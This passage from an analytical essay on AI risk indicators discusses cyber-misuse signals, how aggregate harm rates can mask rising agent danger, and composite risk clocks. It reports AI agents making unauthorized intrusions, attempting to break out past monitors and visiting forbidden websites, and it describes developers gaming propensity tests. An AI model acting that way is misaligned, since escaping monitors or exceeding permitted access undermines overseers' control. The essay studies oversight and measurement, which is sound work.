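| Safeguards and restricted access stop most attempts | Harm rises soon after an unrestricted model reaches the same skill |
| Few attackers use the tools yet | Computers seized from criminals contain little sign of AI use |
| The skill doesn't help where attackers get stuck | Uplift trials find better plans but no more completed attacks |
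| Defenders gain as much as attackers | Repair times fall at least as fast as exploitation times |
| Harm has risen without anyone recording it | Investigators find AI in cases where victims never suspected it |
| The harm is rare and hasn't happened yet | Near misses become more frequent or come closer to disaster |

Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber skills by months, which provides a natural test of whether safeguards on closed models are keeping losses down. If they are, losses should rise once open models reach Astra's level. If defenders benefit as much as attackers, or something else is holding attackers back, the release of those open models should make little difference. A slow rise in losses would be harder to interpret, because criminals also need time to learn.

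Kapoor and Narayanan expect defenders to do well in the long run. They note that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and were free to anyone, yet became mainly defensive tools. Defenders can examine their own systems more deeply than an intruder can. They also concede that earlier transitions were painful, when teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. So if recorded harm stayed flat in the first year after a new capability appeared, that would not prove the danger had passed.

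### Harm rises but rates stay flat

The OECD monitor shows a version of this pattern, with incidents rising in number but not as a share of AI news. The obvious explanation is that AI use has grown.

A flat average can also hide growing danger in one kind of use. For example, the average could stay flat if AI agents became twice as dangerous while ordinary chatbot use grew quickly.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
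|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uses | 90 million | 200 million |
| Harms per million ordinary uses | 1 | 1 |
| Agent uses | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harms per million agent uses | 11 | 22 |
| Total harms | 200 | 420 |
| Harms per million uses overall | 2 | 2 |

The overall rate is 2 per million in both years because safe uses grew fast enough to dilute the dangerous ones. The change would appear only in separate rates for chatbots and agents.

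A third possibility is that models became safer while people gave them riskier work. A developer might halve its agents' error rate, and customers might then let the agents handle payments as well as drafts. Evaluators could detect this by repeating the old tasks with the new model and comparing the results with harm in current use. If the new model does the old tasks more safely but harm per use is unchanged, riskier use has offset the improvement.

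Reporting can produce the same pattern when both the count and the denominator come from the media, as they do in the OECD's comparison. Companies' own records of use would show whether reporting produced the pattern there.

### Near misses rise but losses stay flat

From July 2026, developers disclosed a series of unauthorized intrusions by AI agents, but known damage remained small. Part of the rise in disclosures came from companies searching their old records. To correct for this, developers would need to publish how many records they searched and apply the same search to earlier periods. If the rate of intrusions per million comparable records was just as high in 2025, the agents had not become worse.

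More near misses could also mean that a company is depending more on its safeguards. Suppose agents try to break out ten times as often, while a monitor stops 99% of attempts instead of 90%. The number that get through is unchanged, but stopped attempts rise elevenfold. If the monitor failed, it would now let through ten times as many attempts as it would have before.

Luck is the most worrying explanation. In the earlier example, five near misses that each had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming an accident would still produce no accident 95% of the time, so a year without losses is weak evidence of safety. How close each event came to causing harm is more informative. The flat losses deserve some trust if investigators find that most events ended at the first of several barriers, but not if events increasingly end at the last barrier or because an agent ran out of time.

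The near misses may also have little to do with the losses people fear most. An agent that reads a website it was told to avoid has broken a rule, but the act may share no cause with a major attack. Hopkins advises companies to act on odd warning signs, even ones too rare or ill-defined to chart. Equipment at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, became unusually cold in an incident before the plant's 1998 explosion. The company didn't treat that incident as a warning, and no trend line would have included it.

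### Replacing the panel with one number

Some organizations publish a single clock, partly because a panel of five or six series is hard to remember. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created the Doomsday Clock in 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself, and set it at seven minutes to midnight. A board of experts now sets the time based on nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies, including AI. In January 2026 the board set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet.

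The clock has no fixed unit, so nobody can say what probability 85 seconds represents, or whether moving from 90 seconds to 85 matters as much as moving from 17 minutes to 14. It also doesn't follow danger closely. The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962, but the clock stayed at seven minutes. It next moved in 1963, back to 12 minutes, after the two countries agreed to limit nuclear tests. The *Bulletin* presents the clock as a metaphor rather than a forecast, and the clock has plainly succeeded in getting attention.

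IMD, a Swiss business school, launched an AI Safety Clock in September 2024, with midnight representing uncontrolled artificial general intelligence. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight and had reached 20 a year later. IMD sets it by considering AI's sophistication, its autonomy, its ability to affect the physical world, and regulation. Since three of these four factors describe abilities, the clock may mostly track capability. Readers can't tell from the clock whether a three-minute move came from a better model or a weaker law.

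Combining unlike measurements into one score can hide a large change in danger, no matter which experts are chosen. If dangerous capability rises by 20 points on some index while propensity falls by 20, an equal-weight average stays the same, but danger could have risen or fallen a lot. Greater capability matters most for misuse, where a human supplies the intent, while lower propensity reduces only the harm that agents do unasked. The weights would therefore have to differ for each kind of harm, which would produce several scores instead of one.

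Adding up events is reasonable when they are all measured in the same unit, as in the nuclear precursor program. The program measures each event by the probability of core damage, so the total is meaningful and analysts can trace it back to particular faults. AI researchers could build a similar total for one well-defined outcome, such as an agent causing an outage at a major software supplier. Even then, the total would be no more accurate than the guesses used to calculate it.

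Narayanan and Kapoor would object to relying on any such forecast because they consider probability estimates of catastrophic AI risk ungrounded, with no comparable past events or precise model to base them on. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they urge institutions to respond nimbly to surprises "instead of relying on the false comfort of prediction". A panel fits that advice better than a clock because it can direct attention to a failing safeguard even if no one agrees on the probability of disaster.

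### When developers withhold or game the data

Most of the panel's weakest rows depend on information from companies that could lose business by disclosing it. Gomez and colleagues find that developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. Outsiders who could assess the harm rarely see the event that led to it. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the record in court. If reporting is voluntary, the panel might therefore favor secretive companies over honest ones.

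Developers can also game these measures. A developer can train a model on a known propensity test, lower its ban count by relaxing detection, or define "severe incident" narrowly. Measures of activity are especially easy to inflate, since staff can complete more reviews by reading less carefully.

Pairing indicators reveals some of this if the company controls only one of the pair. The panel can compare a developer's estimate of abusive accounts with police seizures, and its propensity score with results from an outside evaluator's secret scenarios. If the developer's figures improve while the independent ones get worse, the panel has reason to investigate. This check doesn't work where no outside record exists, as with models that a company uses only internally. Random access to the logs is then the only real substitute.

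The law can also change what companies choose to record. Casper and colleagues want developers to document risks and courts to compare each developer's documents with its competitors', so that careful work becomes an advantage. They respond to the objection that this would burden companies by saying that leading developers have already promised to do much of it. Their February 2025 review of seven jurisdictions found that none fully required independent risk assessments, though China, the EU and South Korea did so in part. The newer reporting laws improve data on incidents but not on use.

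Aviation takes nearly the opposite approach to near misses. As Gomez and colleagues note, international rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, so that people have less reason to hide mistakes. Courtroom comparison conflicts with blame-free reporting if both cover the same documents, because an engineer who expects a lawsuit will write less. Lawmakers could separate the two by protecting prompt reports of near misses from use in lawsuits, while keeping companies liable for actual harm and penalizing those that conceal events. A developer would then benefit from reporting an agent's escape on the day it happened, and would risk a penalty if an auditor found the escape first.
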